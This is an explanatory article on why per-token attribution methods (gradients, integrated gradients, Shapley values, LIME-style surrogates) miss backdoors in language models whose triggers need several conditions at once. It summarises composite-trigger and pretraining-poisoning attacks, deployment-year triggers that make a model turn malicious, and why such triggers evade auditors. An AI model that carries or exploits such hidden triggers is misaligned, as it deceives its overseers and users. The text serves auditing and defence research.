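# Why per-token attribution misses backdoors and other behavior that needs several conditions at once

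## Attribution scores and behavior that needs several conditions at once

Feature attribution methods explain a single model output by giving each part of the input a score. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens (words and word fragments), and a high score means the token pushed the model toward that output. Developers use these scores to debug classifiers and to trace an answer to its source passage, and security researchers use them to look for words that trigger hidden behavior. But the scores treat tokens one at a time, and some behavior depends on several conditions being met at once.

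Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, built a backdoor that needs two words at once. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to name the emotion in a short message. Each prompt contained an instruction and the message. If one ordinary adverb appeared in the instruction and a different one appeared in the message, the model answered "joy" whatever the message was about. It did this on 100% of the test prompts that had both words in place. With one word missing, or with the words in the wrong parts of the prompt, it gave a mistaken "joy" at most 2.06% of the time. Either word alone had essentially no effect, since an untampered model made the same mistake on 2 to 3% of those prompts, and the remaining errors look like ordinary misclassification.

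### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A triggered input contains the complete trigger, while a clean input contains only part of it or none. The activation rate is the share of inputs of a given kind on which the hidden behavior appears. Most papers call this the "attack success rate" when the inputs are triggered. The false trigger rate is the activation rate on inputs that contain only part of the trigger or have it in the wrong arrangement. Huang and colleagues calculate the false trigger rate only over prompts whose correct answer differs from the planted one, so when the planted answer is "joy", they exclude messages that really are joyful.

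A conjunctive trigger is one that works only when all of its conditions hold together, and *k* is the number of conditions. In the example, *k* is 2 if "this word in the instruction" counts as one condition. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) uses "composite trigger" for the conjunctive kind and "multi-trigger" for a model with several triggers, any one of which is enough. *Lethe* (2025) uses "multi-trigger" for attacks in which every trigger must appear.

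Context-gated behavior occurs in response to a request only in certain contexts. Obidov and Guo mention models that turn malicious when the prompt states a particular year, a cue that the model is in deployment. The behavior requires both the request and the context, even when no single word conveys the context.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, which they then turned into a command-line agent using clean data. Given 32 tries per prompt, the agent produced the planted command at least once on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. On a standard set of clean prompts, the rate was 0.0%. Poisoned and unpoisoned models scored within a point of each other on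 general benchmarks after pretraining, so capability tests would not reveal the backdoor. The triggers in these experiments are matched strings, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether compositional triggers would last as well.

### Turning a prompt into numbers

A feature is any piece of the input that an analyst chooses to score, such as a token, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six features if each word counts as one. Masking a feature means deleting it or replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

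The value function $v(S)$ is the number an analyst gets from the model after keeping the features in the set $S$ and masking the rest. If $N$ is the set of all features, $v(N)$ is the value on the original prompt. For a sentiment classifier, $v$ might be the logit of the positive class, the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. For generated text, $v$ usually measures how probable the original response is when part of the prompt is masked.

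These choices matter. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ in only three respects: how they remove features, which model output they examine, and how they summarize the effects as a score for each feature.

Removing a feature also requires a baseline, the reference input that represents the feature's absence. For images this is often a black picture, and for text it is commonly an embedding vector of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a two-feature example in which the scores depend on the baseline. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients, defined below, gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second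 feature 1, because the baseline already contains the first. Likewise, if the reference prompt happened to include one word of a two-word trigger, the other word would get all the credit.

### The main marginal scores

Marginal attribution, as Kang and colleagues use the term, gives each feature one number for its own effect and has no term for combinations. (Sarpong and Commey also use "marginal" in a different sense, for a way of filling in absent features.) Per-token saliency is the most common kind. Five scores cover most of what people use in practice. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output as a function of its numerical input $x$, and $x'$ is the baseline.

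**Gradient.** The score is the slope of the output with respect to one feature:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For tokens, software often multiplies the gradient by the embedding, a variant called gradient × input. Either version takes about one backward pass through the model. Both are limited because a gradient describes the function only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output.

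**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. The scores sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, the total change in output.

**Leave-one-out**, or occlusion. Mask one feature, keep everything else, and record the drop:

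$$\phi_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

This costs one extra model run per feature and is probably the easiest of the five to interpret.

**Shapley value.** This one comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start from a fully masked prompt and restore the features one by one in random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment $i$ arrives:

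$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ came before $i$. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use sampling.

**Linear surrogate.** Mask many random subsets, record $v$ for each, and fit a straight-line model to the results. Its weights $w_i$ are the scores:

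$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-w_0-\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The function $\pi$ sets how much each masked prompt counts. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, counts masked prompts more when they resemble the original. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, and regression with this penalty is called LASSO. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LASSO to language models with uniformly random masks. In one of its examples, 32 masked runs were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

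The five methods are more closely related than they look from their formulas. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that a linear surrogate with one specific choice of $\pi$ and no penalty returns the Shapley values exactly. The methods can still give different results for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values split the credit evenly, because neither feature raises the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

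Lundberg and Lee also wrote down the form that many such explanations share,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. Gradients and leave-one-out scores need not add up to the output in this way, but they too end in one number per feature. There is no slot for a product such as $z_1z_2$. In the review sentence, marginal methods therefore give positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails" separately, when the praise comes from the pair. Interaction scores add the missing terms, at a considerable cost in model runs.

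*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a single prompt, that the problem can occur without a backdoor or an attacker. GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time on a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based method, attributed the failures to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but substituting "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. When the researchers replaced four words together, both occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", the failures nearly disappeared.

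Marginal scores are still in everyday use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs gradient × input, occlusion and surrogate scores on six language models. Researchers are also still inventing new ones. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues introduced gradient-based token scores in *Jacobian Scopes* in January 2026.

### AND, OR, sums and thresholds

"Several words matter" can describe quite different rules. Suppose three features affect a behavior, and $v$ measures the behavior from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The table gives $v$ for each number of these features in the input.

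| Rule | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (all needed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR (any one is enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum (each adds its share) | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Threshold (at least two) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A conjunctive trigger is the AND row. With only two features a threshold collapses into AND or OR, which is why the table has three. For two features, one quantity separates the remaining rules. It is the interaction, the part of the combined effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

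$$I=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

It equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. Sums also occur in real models. In the 98-sentence example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, two sentences drove most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear surrogate describes such cases accurately.

Whether a rule counts as a sum or an AND also depends on the value function. Suppose the logit of a hidden behavior starts at −10 and each of two words adds 7. The logit is then −10 with neither word, −3 with one and 4 with both, which is a plain sum. The corresponding probabilities are roughly 0%, 5% and 98%, which look like an AND that occasionally fires on one word. The interaction is about 0.89 in probabilities but exactly zero in logits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to logit-scaled probabilities because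 a linear model is poorly suited to a quantity bounded between 0 and 1. A side effect is that a rule that looks like an AND in probabilities can appear as a sum.

Rules can also be nested. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that requires both a particular token and an input above a certain length. This is an AND rule in which one condition is itself a threshold, and every token counts toward the length. Unless the input is barely over the threshold, deleting any single filler word leaves the length condition satisfied, so no single word accounts for it.

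### Three separate questions

Discussions of hidden behavior tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a model hides a behavior at all is a yes-or-no question about the whole model. Obidov and Guo cite PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects the weights of an adapter (a small add-on that specializes a model) and labels it safe or backdoored. It doesn't identify which inputs would trigger the backdoor.

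Explaining what sets the behavior off means stating a rule, such as "this word in the instruction and that word in the message". Trigger inversion tries to find such a rule by using search or optimization to reconstruct an unknown trigger.

Marginal attribution is a tool for finding the handful of words in a single prompt that set off a behavior. It requires a prompt on which the behavior occurred.

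Some useful tools answer none of the three questions. Obidov and Guo's own detector monitors an adapter for unusual spikes of activity. It rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts in their tests, but it doesn't identify the words responsible or the rule behind them. It protects a deployed system well, but an investigator would still have to work out the trigger. Anyone who knows the rule can answer the other two questions by checking a prompt for the words. But a person who saw a forced "joy" and correctly picked out both adverbs in the prompt would not yet know the rule, because they would still have to test whether one adverb was enough. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model often has no such prompt, only clean inputs on which the model behaves normally.

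## Inputs without the trigger: why single-feature scores stay near zero

Suppose the auditor's model has a trigger made of three words, and none of the available prompts contains all three. The simplest way to write such a rule is as a product:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and $f=1$ means the hidden behavior appears. A single zero makes the product zero, so $f$ is 0 on every clean input.

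### The product example

The gradient for one feature is the product of all the others:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\prod_{j\neq i}x_j$$

Because $f$ is a straight line in each feature separately, this is also the exact effect of a single insertion, in which the auditor adds one missing condition to the prompt, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. With three conditions, the clean inputs look like this, apart from reorderings:

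| Conditions that hold | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient for $x_2$ | Gradient for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If two or more conditions are missing, every gradient is exactly zero, because adding any one correct word still leaves another missing. If only one condition is missing, its feature gets a gradient of 1 and the rest get 0. With a three-word trigger, the two words already in the prompt then look irrelevant, although the trigger needs them.

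The other marginal scores miss even this near-complete case. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and linear surrogates all remove parts of the prompt, and a clean prompt with some words removed is still clean. As long as the baseline contains none of the conditions, $v(S)=0$ for every subset $S$, and all three methods return only zeros. Integrated gradients also returns zeros, because it multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance between input and baseline. That distance is zero for absent features, and the slope is zero along the whole path for those that are present.

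These zeros are correct, because the words in a clean prompt contribute nothing to the hidden behavior. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the same product and examines how well a set of scores can predict the output for a blank input with some of the original input's features inserted. On any input that lacks a condition, all-zero scores make no errors. But a model without a backdoor gets the same zeros, so an auditor can't tell the two models apart from these scores.

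### Averaging over a dataset

Averaging over many prompts looks like a way out, since some of them will come close to the trigger by chance. Suppose each condition holds independently with probability $p$. The effect of a feature is 1 if the other $k-1$ conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, so its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]=p^{\,k-1}$$

For $p=0.001$ and $k=3$ this is one in a million. Two conditions would give one in a thousand, and four would give one in a billion. Leaving out the few triggered prompts, which the auditor doesn't have anyway, lowers the figure by about a tenth of a percent.

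The average effect of a given feature comes entirely from rare near misses, the roughly one prompt in a million that contains the other two conditions. Those prompts show the feature's full effect, and the others show none. In a dataset of 100,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance that none is a near miss, in which case the measured average is exactly zero. The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the same difficulty for rare behavior in general. Once a probability is far below one over the sample size, the sample average is almost always 0 and can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. A bigger dataset would not be enough in practice, because nearly every word in a trained network has some small effect on every output, and the auditor would have to distinguish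 an average of one in a million from those effects.

The same factor appears in a method that averages over the other features by design. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) builds its scores up from very simple rules. One rule takes two features, each between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 only if the first lies in the interval $(a,b]$ and the second in $(c,d]$. When the first feature is inside its interval, its score is $d-c$, the width of the *other* interval. If each interval covers a thousandth of the range, each feature scores at most 0.001, which is $p^{k-1}$ for $k=2$.

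Ranking features by average effect can put the most common condition last, even when every condition is equally necessary. Suppose a behavior needs three conditions, two that each hold in 0.1% of prompts and a third that holds in 90%. The average effect of each rare condition is 0.0009, while that of the common one is 0.000001. The common condition could be a sign of deployment that appears in most production prompts, and an auditor using this ranking would put it last.

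### Premises and objections

The argument that single-feature scores won't expose a conjunctive trigger needs three premises:

- The auditor has only clean inputs.
- The conditions are rare and occur independently, so near misses are scarce.
- The rule is a strict AND, so an incomplete trigger has no effect on the number the auditor measures.

If all three hold, the scores on almost every available prompt are the same as they would be for a model without the backdoor. This is true even if the auditor knows which hidden behavior to measure, as they must to compute a gradient of $f$.

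The assumption that the auditor has only clean inputs fails if somebody has already seen the backdoor triggered, which becomes more likely after release. With $p=0.001$ and $k=3$, about one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the full trigger. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that large-scale use can make such improbable events eventually certain. Someone would still have to notice the strange output and keep the prompt. Before release, the auditor's main hope is to construct a triggered input, and the computation needed to find one grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary. An attacker who knows the trigger words doesn't need to search and can produce the behavior at will.

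The other conditions may hold together more often than assumed, for two reasons. First, words that belong to the same subject tend to occur together. The average effect of a feature is the probability that all the other conditions hold, whether or not they are independent. If two of the three words appear together in one prompt out of 5,000, the average effect of the third is 0.0002, or 200 times the figure for independent words. Second, the auditor can choose the prompts. If each condition held in a tenth of them, the average effect would be 1%, and a few hundred prompts would probably include a near miss. But choosing such prompts requires a good guess about the trigger.

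Wu and Hilton tried to automate the choice. They took transformers with one, two and four layers and picked target tokens that were the model's top prediction with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method had 65,536 model calls to estimate that probability, while establishing the true value took about 4.3 billion runs. One method made each input token more or less frequent according to its average gradient on the target's logit, so a marginal score guided the search. Another searched over whole prompts, favoring those with a high target logit. Both clearly beat plain sampling. The token-by-token method did better on the smaller models and the whole-prompt method on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more interactions between tokens in larger models. They warn that average token effects can mislead the search when, for example, the logit is high only if the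 last two tokens match.

So reweighting can overcome rarity, but only if there is a gradient to follow. Wu and Hilton's targets were natural outputs with logits that change gradually. In the product example with two conditions missing, every gradient is zero, so the search has no direction. Parulekar and Liu report that on the rarest targets, searches over inputs often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. Their method works on the model's internal activations instead. It splits the rare event into a chain of more common steps, each conditional on the one before, and multiplies the step probabilities. This can produce an estimate without a triggering prompt, but it depends on a fitted model of which activations are typical. An auditor might learn from the estimate that a behavior is possible, but not which words produce it.

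The premise of a strict AND is probably the most vulnerable, because nothing forces a trained network to compute a product. In the earlier example of two words that each add 7 to a logit, one word alone barely changes the probability of the behavior, but the change in the logit is easy to see. An auditor who knows which output to watch should therefore measure logits rather than count answers. Models can come close to a strict AND in their answers. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a trained two-condition backdoor worked on 80.9% of prompts with both conditions, and accuracy stayed around 94% when either one was missing. But accuracy only counts answers, so the logits may still have moved. Some partial triggers do produce the full behavior, and finding out how often requires experiments on trained models.

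### The impossibility theorems

The product is one hand-picked function. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which most people would consider strengths.

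Suppose someone uses the scores to test a hypothesis about the model near a given input, such as that raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The quality of the test depends on how often it accepts a true hypothesis and how often it rejects a false one. For a coin flip, these two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, no test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a total above 1.

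A function of one feature shows how this can happen. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=3x-2x^2$ go from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, because their slopes at the input are 1 and −1. The score depends on the function's values at the two endpoints, so it doesn't show how the function responds to a small change near the input. Sarpong and Commey found this kind of misreading in published applied papers, where a score is described as the amount the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit.

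The example works because $x$ can take values other than 0 and 1. The theorems also assume inputs that are continuous or have many possible values, so they don't cover the product example, whose features are 0 or 1. They are closer to the case of integrated gradients computed on token embeddings, which are continuous. For the 0/1 case, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that there are arbitrarily many true-or-false classifiers whose SHAP scores can mislead a human decision-maker. No theorem is needed to see that the backdoored model in the product example gets the same zeros as a harmless one.

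The guarantee fails in the worst case over all models in the class, but this does not prove that attribution is useless. Attribution may work much better on a particular trained network. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, when the question is about very small changes. This exception helps little with backdoors, because swapping one word for another changes the embedding by a large amount.

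One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, under a smoothness condition, any complete and linear method that gives unused features a score of zero must stay close to gradient × input. The gap depends on how strongly the model curves. They consider these requirements too restrictive and keep only linearity. This avoids the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't help with rare conjunctions. In their own two-interval rule, each condition's score still shrinks as the other condition's interval narrows.

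*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if features are correlated and many different models fit the data about equally well. The proof was checked in the Lean proof assistant. The result matters most for people who retrain models and want the same explanation each time, which is not the problem facing an auditor with one fixed model.

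Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. In general, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features. A pure product is an exception if the auditor has a short list of candidate words, because one prompt containing all of them would complete the trigger. But in Huang and colleagues' backdoor, each word had to be in the correct part of the prompt, so a prompt with the right words in the wrong places would not have triggered it.

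## Inputs with the trigger: why scores name the words but not the rule

Now suppose the auditor has a prompt that sets off the hidden behavior, perhaps because a user reported a strange answer. The scores are no longer all zero, and the trigger words often stand out. But the auditor also needs to know how those words combine to cause the behavior, and most marginal scores don't show this even in the simplest case.

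### Two words under three rules

Suppose a prompt has two suspicious words, and $v$ is 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. Three rules that fit these values are AND ($x_1x_2$), OR ($x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$) and a plain average, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The table gives the two words' scores under each rule. Single insertion here means adding one word to a fully masked prompt.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | Single insertion | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
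|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| OR | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Average | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows because it averages over the order in which the words arrive. Under AND, the word that arrives last causes the whole change. Under OR, the word that arrives first does. With two words there are only two orders, and each word comes first in one and last in the other, so it gets ½ either way. For integrated gradients, both words rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. At a point $\alpha$ on the path, the slope for either word is $\alpha$ under AND, $1-\alpha$ under OR and ½ under the average, and all three have the same integral:

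$$\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\tfrac12\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

More computation would not break the tie. Shapley values add up to the total change and give interchangeable features equal scores. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) calls the second property the symmetry axiom. Together, these properties force (½, ½) for any rule that treats the two words alike. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is symmetric too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states the general limitation that individual Shapley values can't show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

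The filter needed to disable the backdoor depends on the rule. Under AND, removing either word is enough. Under OR, the filter has to remove both, and under the average, removing one word leaves the behavior at half strength. An auditor who has only the scores (½, ½) can't tell which filter would work.

Leave-one-out does distinguish the rules here, and subtracting the insertion score from it gives the exact interaction (1, −1 and 0). But with three words, both scores can fail. If any two of the three are enough to trigger the behavior, removing one word from the full prompt changes nothing, and neither does adding one to a blank prompt. All three words then score 0 on both measures, just like irrelevant words. Their Shapley values are ⅓ each, the same as for a three-word AND.

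Ten features form 1,023 groups, and ten scores can't in general give the effect of removing each group. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about leave-one-out, integrated gradients and three related methods. It proves that their scores predict the effect of removing every possible group only if the model behaves linearly. All five methods agree in that case, so if two of them disagree on a prompt, the model is not simply adding up its features. Such disagreement is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because it is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

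### Longer triggers and smaller shares

With $k$ conditions joined by AND, a condition gets credit in the Shapley calculation only when it is the last of the $k$ to arrive. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/k$. Irrelevant tokens in the prompt make no difference to this. For integrated gradients, the slope for one condition is the product of the other $k-1$, all of which equal $\alpha$:

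$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\alpha^{k-1}\,d\alpha=\frac1k$$

Leave-one-out gives every condition a score of 1 however many there are, since removing any of them stops the behavior.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend this to functions that mix separate and joint effects. They show that fourteen methods differ only in how they divide these effects among the features. Their example is a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 if a book is visible, plus 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all visible. With all three objects in view, the score is 5. Leave-one-out gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9 because it counts the joint effect three times. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. Integrated gradients splits a joint effect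 in proportion to each feature's exponent, so in $x_1^2x_2$ the first feature gets two-thirds.

Deng and colleagues consider it a fault to count a joint effect more than once, which is reasonable if the scores are supposed to divide up the output. But the repeated counting helps someone looking for a trigger, because it keeps the scores from shrinking as the trigger gets longer.

The shrinking scores make the trigger harder to find in a long prompt. Suppose ten of 300 tokens form the trigger. Ideally, the ten score 0.1 each, the other 290 score 0, and the trigger is at the top of the list. In a trained network, other tokens also influence the output, and an ordinary token that contributes 0.15 by itself would outrank every trigger token. A sorted list also doesn't show that the behavior needs all ten trigger tokens at once.

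Tokenization also affects the scores. Suppose a two-word trigger has one word of one token and one of three, and masking any token keeps the model from recognizing that word. The model then computes an AND over four tokens. The one-token word gets a total score of ¼ and the three-token word gets ¾, although both words are equally necessary.

Estimating Shapley values by sampling can also miss some of the trigger words. Each random order credits only the condition added last. With ten conditions and 20 random orders, any given condition has a 12% chance of never being last, so on average about one of the ten trigger words would get a score of zero. On a 300-token prompt, the sampling would take some 6,000 model runs, compared with 301 for leave-one-out.

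### How well a straight line can fit an AND

Kang and colleagues measure how much a linear surrogate misses using what they call faithfulness. This is the usual $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, taken over all possible ways of masking the prompt. This is the same as masking each feature with probability one half.

For an AND, the best possible $R^2$ has a simple formula. Let $u_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ is kept and −1 if it is masked. The rule then expands into

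$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1+u_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^k}\Big(1+\sum_i u_i+\sum_{i<j}u_iu_j+\dots+u_1u_2\cdots u_k\Big)$$

The bracket contains $2^k$ terms, all with the same weight. Under random half-masking the terms are uncorrelated, and all except the constant vary equally, so each of those $2^k-1$ terms accounts for an equal share of the variation. A linear surrogate can reproduce only the $k$ terms that contain a single condition. Hence

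$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

An OR gives the same $R^2$ as an AND, because it is an AND with "kept" and "masked" exchanged, while an average gives an $R^2$ of 1. An auditor can therefore tell from a low $R^2$ that the words' effects don't simply add up, but not how they combine.

In the expansion, each condition's weight is $2^{1-k}$, which also shrinks as $k$ grows, and much faster than $1/k$. The table compares the scores for one condition of a pure AND.

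| Conditions ($k$) | Leave-one-out | Shapley value, integrated gradients | LIME-style surrogate | Half-masking surrogate | Best $R^2$ under half-masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

These values assume unlimited samples. In a small sample, the full trigger may never appear, and then every weight is zero. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, 32 samples were enough for a 98-sentence context. Among 32 half-masked prompts, there is a 36% chance that none contains all five words of a five-word trigger. For a ten-word trigger, the chance is 97%.

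LIME does better with long triggers because many of its samples lose only a few words. For each sample, it first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). In a long prompt, all ten words of a trigger survive in about 9% of samples, compared with 0.1% under half-masking. If all samples count equally, Mardaoui and Garreau's general formula implies a weight of about $6/((k+1)(k+2))$ for each condition, which gives the values in the LIME column. They also prove that LIME gives large weights to the decisive words in simple decision trees, so it can pick out trigger words in cases like these.

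The user has to choose how strongly LIME favors samples that resemble the original, and Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled way to make this choice. In one of their examples, the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they varied the setting.

### The "never fails" example

An additive explanation can have more difficulty with ordinary language than with a pure AND. In Kang and colleagues' review sentence, "never" and "fails" both get positive marginal scores, but masking "never" turns the model's sentiment score negative.

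Both words can have positive Shapley values even if each lowers the score on its own. Suppose the sentiment score is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails", and 2 with both. "Never" lowers the score by 1 if it is unmasked first and raises it by 4 if it is unmasked second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. "Fails" lowers the score by 2 or raises it by 3, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

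Using these scores to predict the sentiment of "Her acting fails to impress" gives 0.5, which is mild praise, but the model's actual score is −2. The best straight-line fit under half-masking has an $R^2$ of only 0.29, compared with 0.67 for a two-word AND, because each word alone pushes the sentiment in the opposite direction from the pair. The scores identify the two words that matter but misrepresent the effect of "fails" without "never".

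### Saturation

Plain gradients can miss the trigger words even when the whole trigger is present. In the product formula, each condition has a gradient of 1 on a triggered input, but a network may implement the same AND as a steep threshold:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x_1+x_2-1.5)}}$$

The probability of the hidden behavior is 0.00005 with one word and 0.99995 with both. On inputs of 0 and 1, this is practically the same rule as $x_1x_2$. On the triggered input, leave-one-out gives each word a score of nearly 1, but the gradient for each word is about 0.0009 because the curve is almost flat there. The gradient shrinks further as the model becomes more confident. This problem is known as saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of the model's output around the input.

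Using the logit instead of the probability fixes the problem in this example, since the logit's gradient is 20 for each word, but it doesn't help if the flattening happens deeper inside the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example in which two inputs feed a sum that stops rising at 1. This acts as an OR. When both inputs are on, neither changing one slightly nor switching it off affects the output, so the gradient and leave-one-out both fail.

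DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Because it uses these differences instead of slopes, it can give a nonzero score where the gradient is zero. But for the minimum of two inputs, the basic version gives all the credit to the smaller one, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues say this can hide that both inputs are relevant. The minimum is a natural form of AND for features that vary in strength, so an auditor using either method might find only one of two trigger words. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, which brings the scores closer to Shapley values.

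Integrated gradients can still work when the output is flat around the input, but if the output rises steeply somewhere along the path, it needs enough steps to capture the rise. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the total change in output and to increase the number of steps if they don't. This check would catch a numerical error, but it doesn't distinguish the rules in the first table, because the (½, ½) scores pass it under every rule.

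### Dependence on the baseline

Each condition gets a $1/k$ share only if the baseline contains none of the conditions. If the baseline contains $m$ of them, those $m$ score zero and each of the others scores $1/(k-m)$, so a four-part trigger could look like a two-part one.

*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalent problem for images. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel no score, even if the pixel is essential, so it would miss a trigger made of black pixels.

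In text, attribution also misses a condition that requires something to be absent. Suppose a backdoor works only if the prompt contains no greeting. The blank baseline has no greeting either, and masking words can't add one. No token in the prompt corresponds to this condition, so no token gets a score for it.

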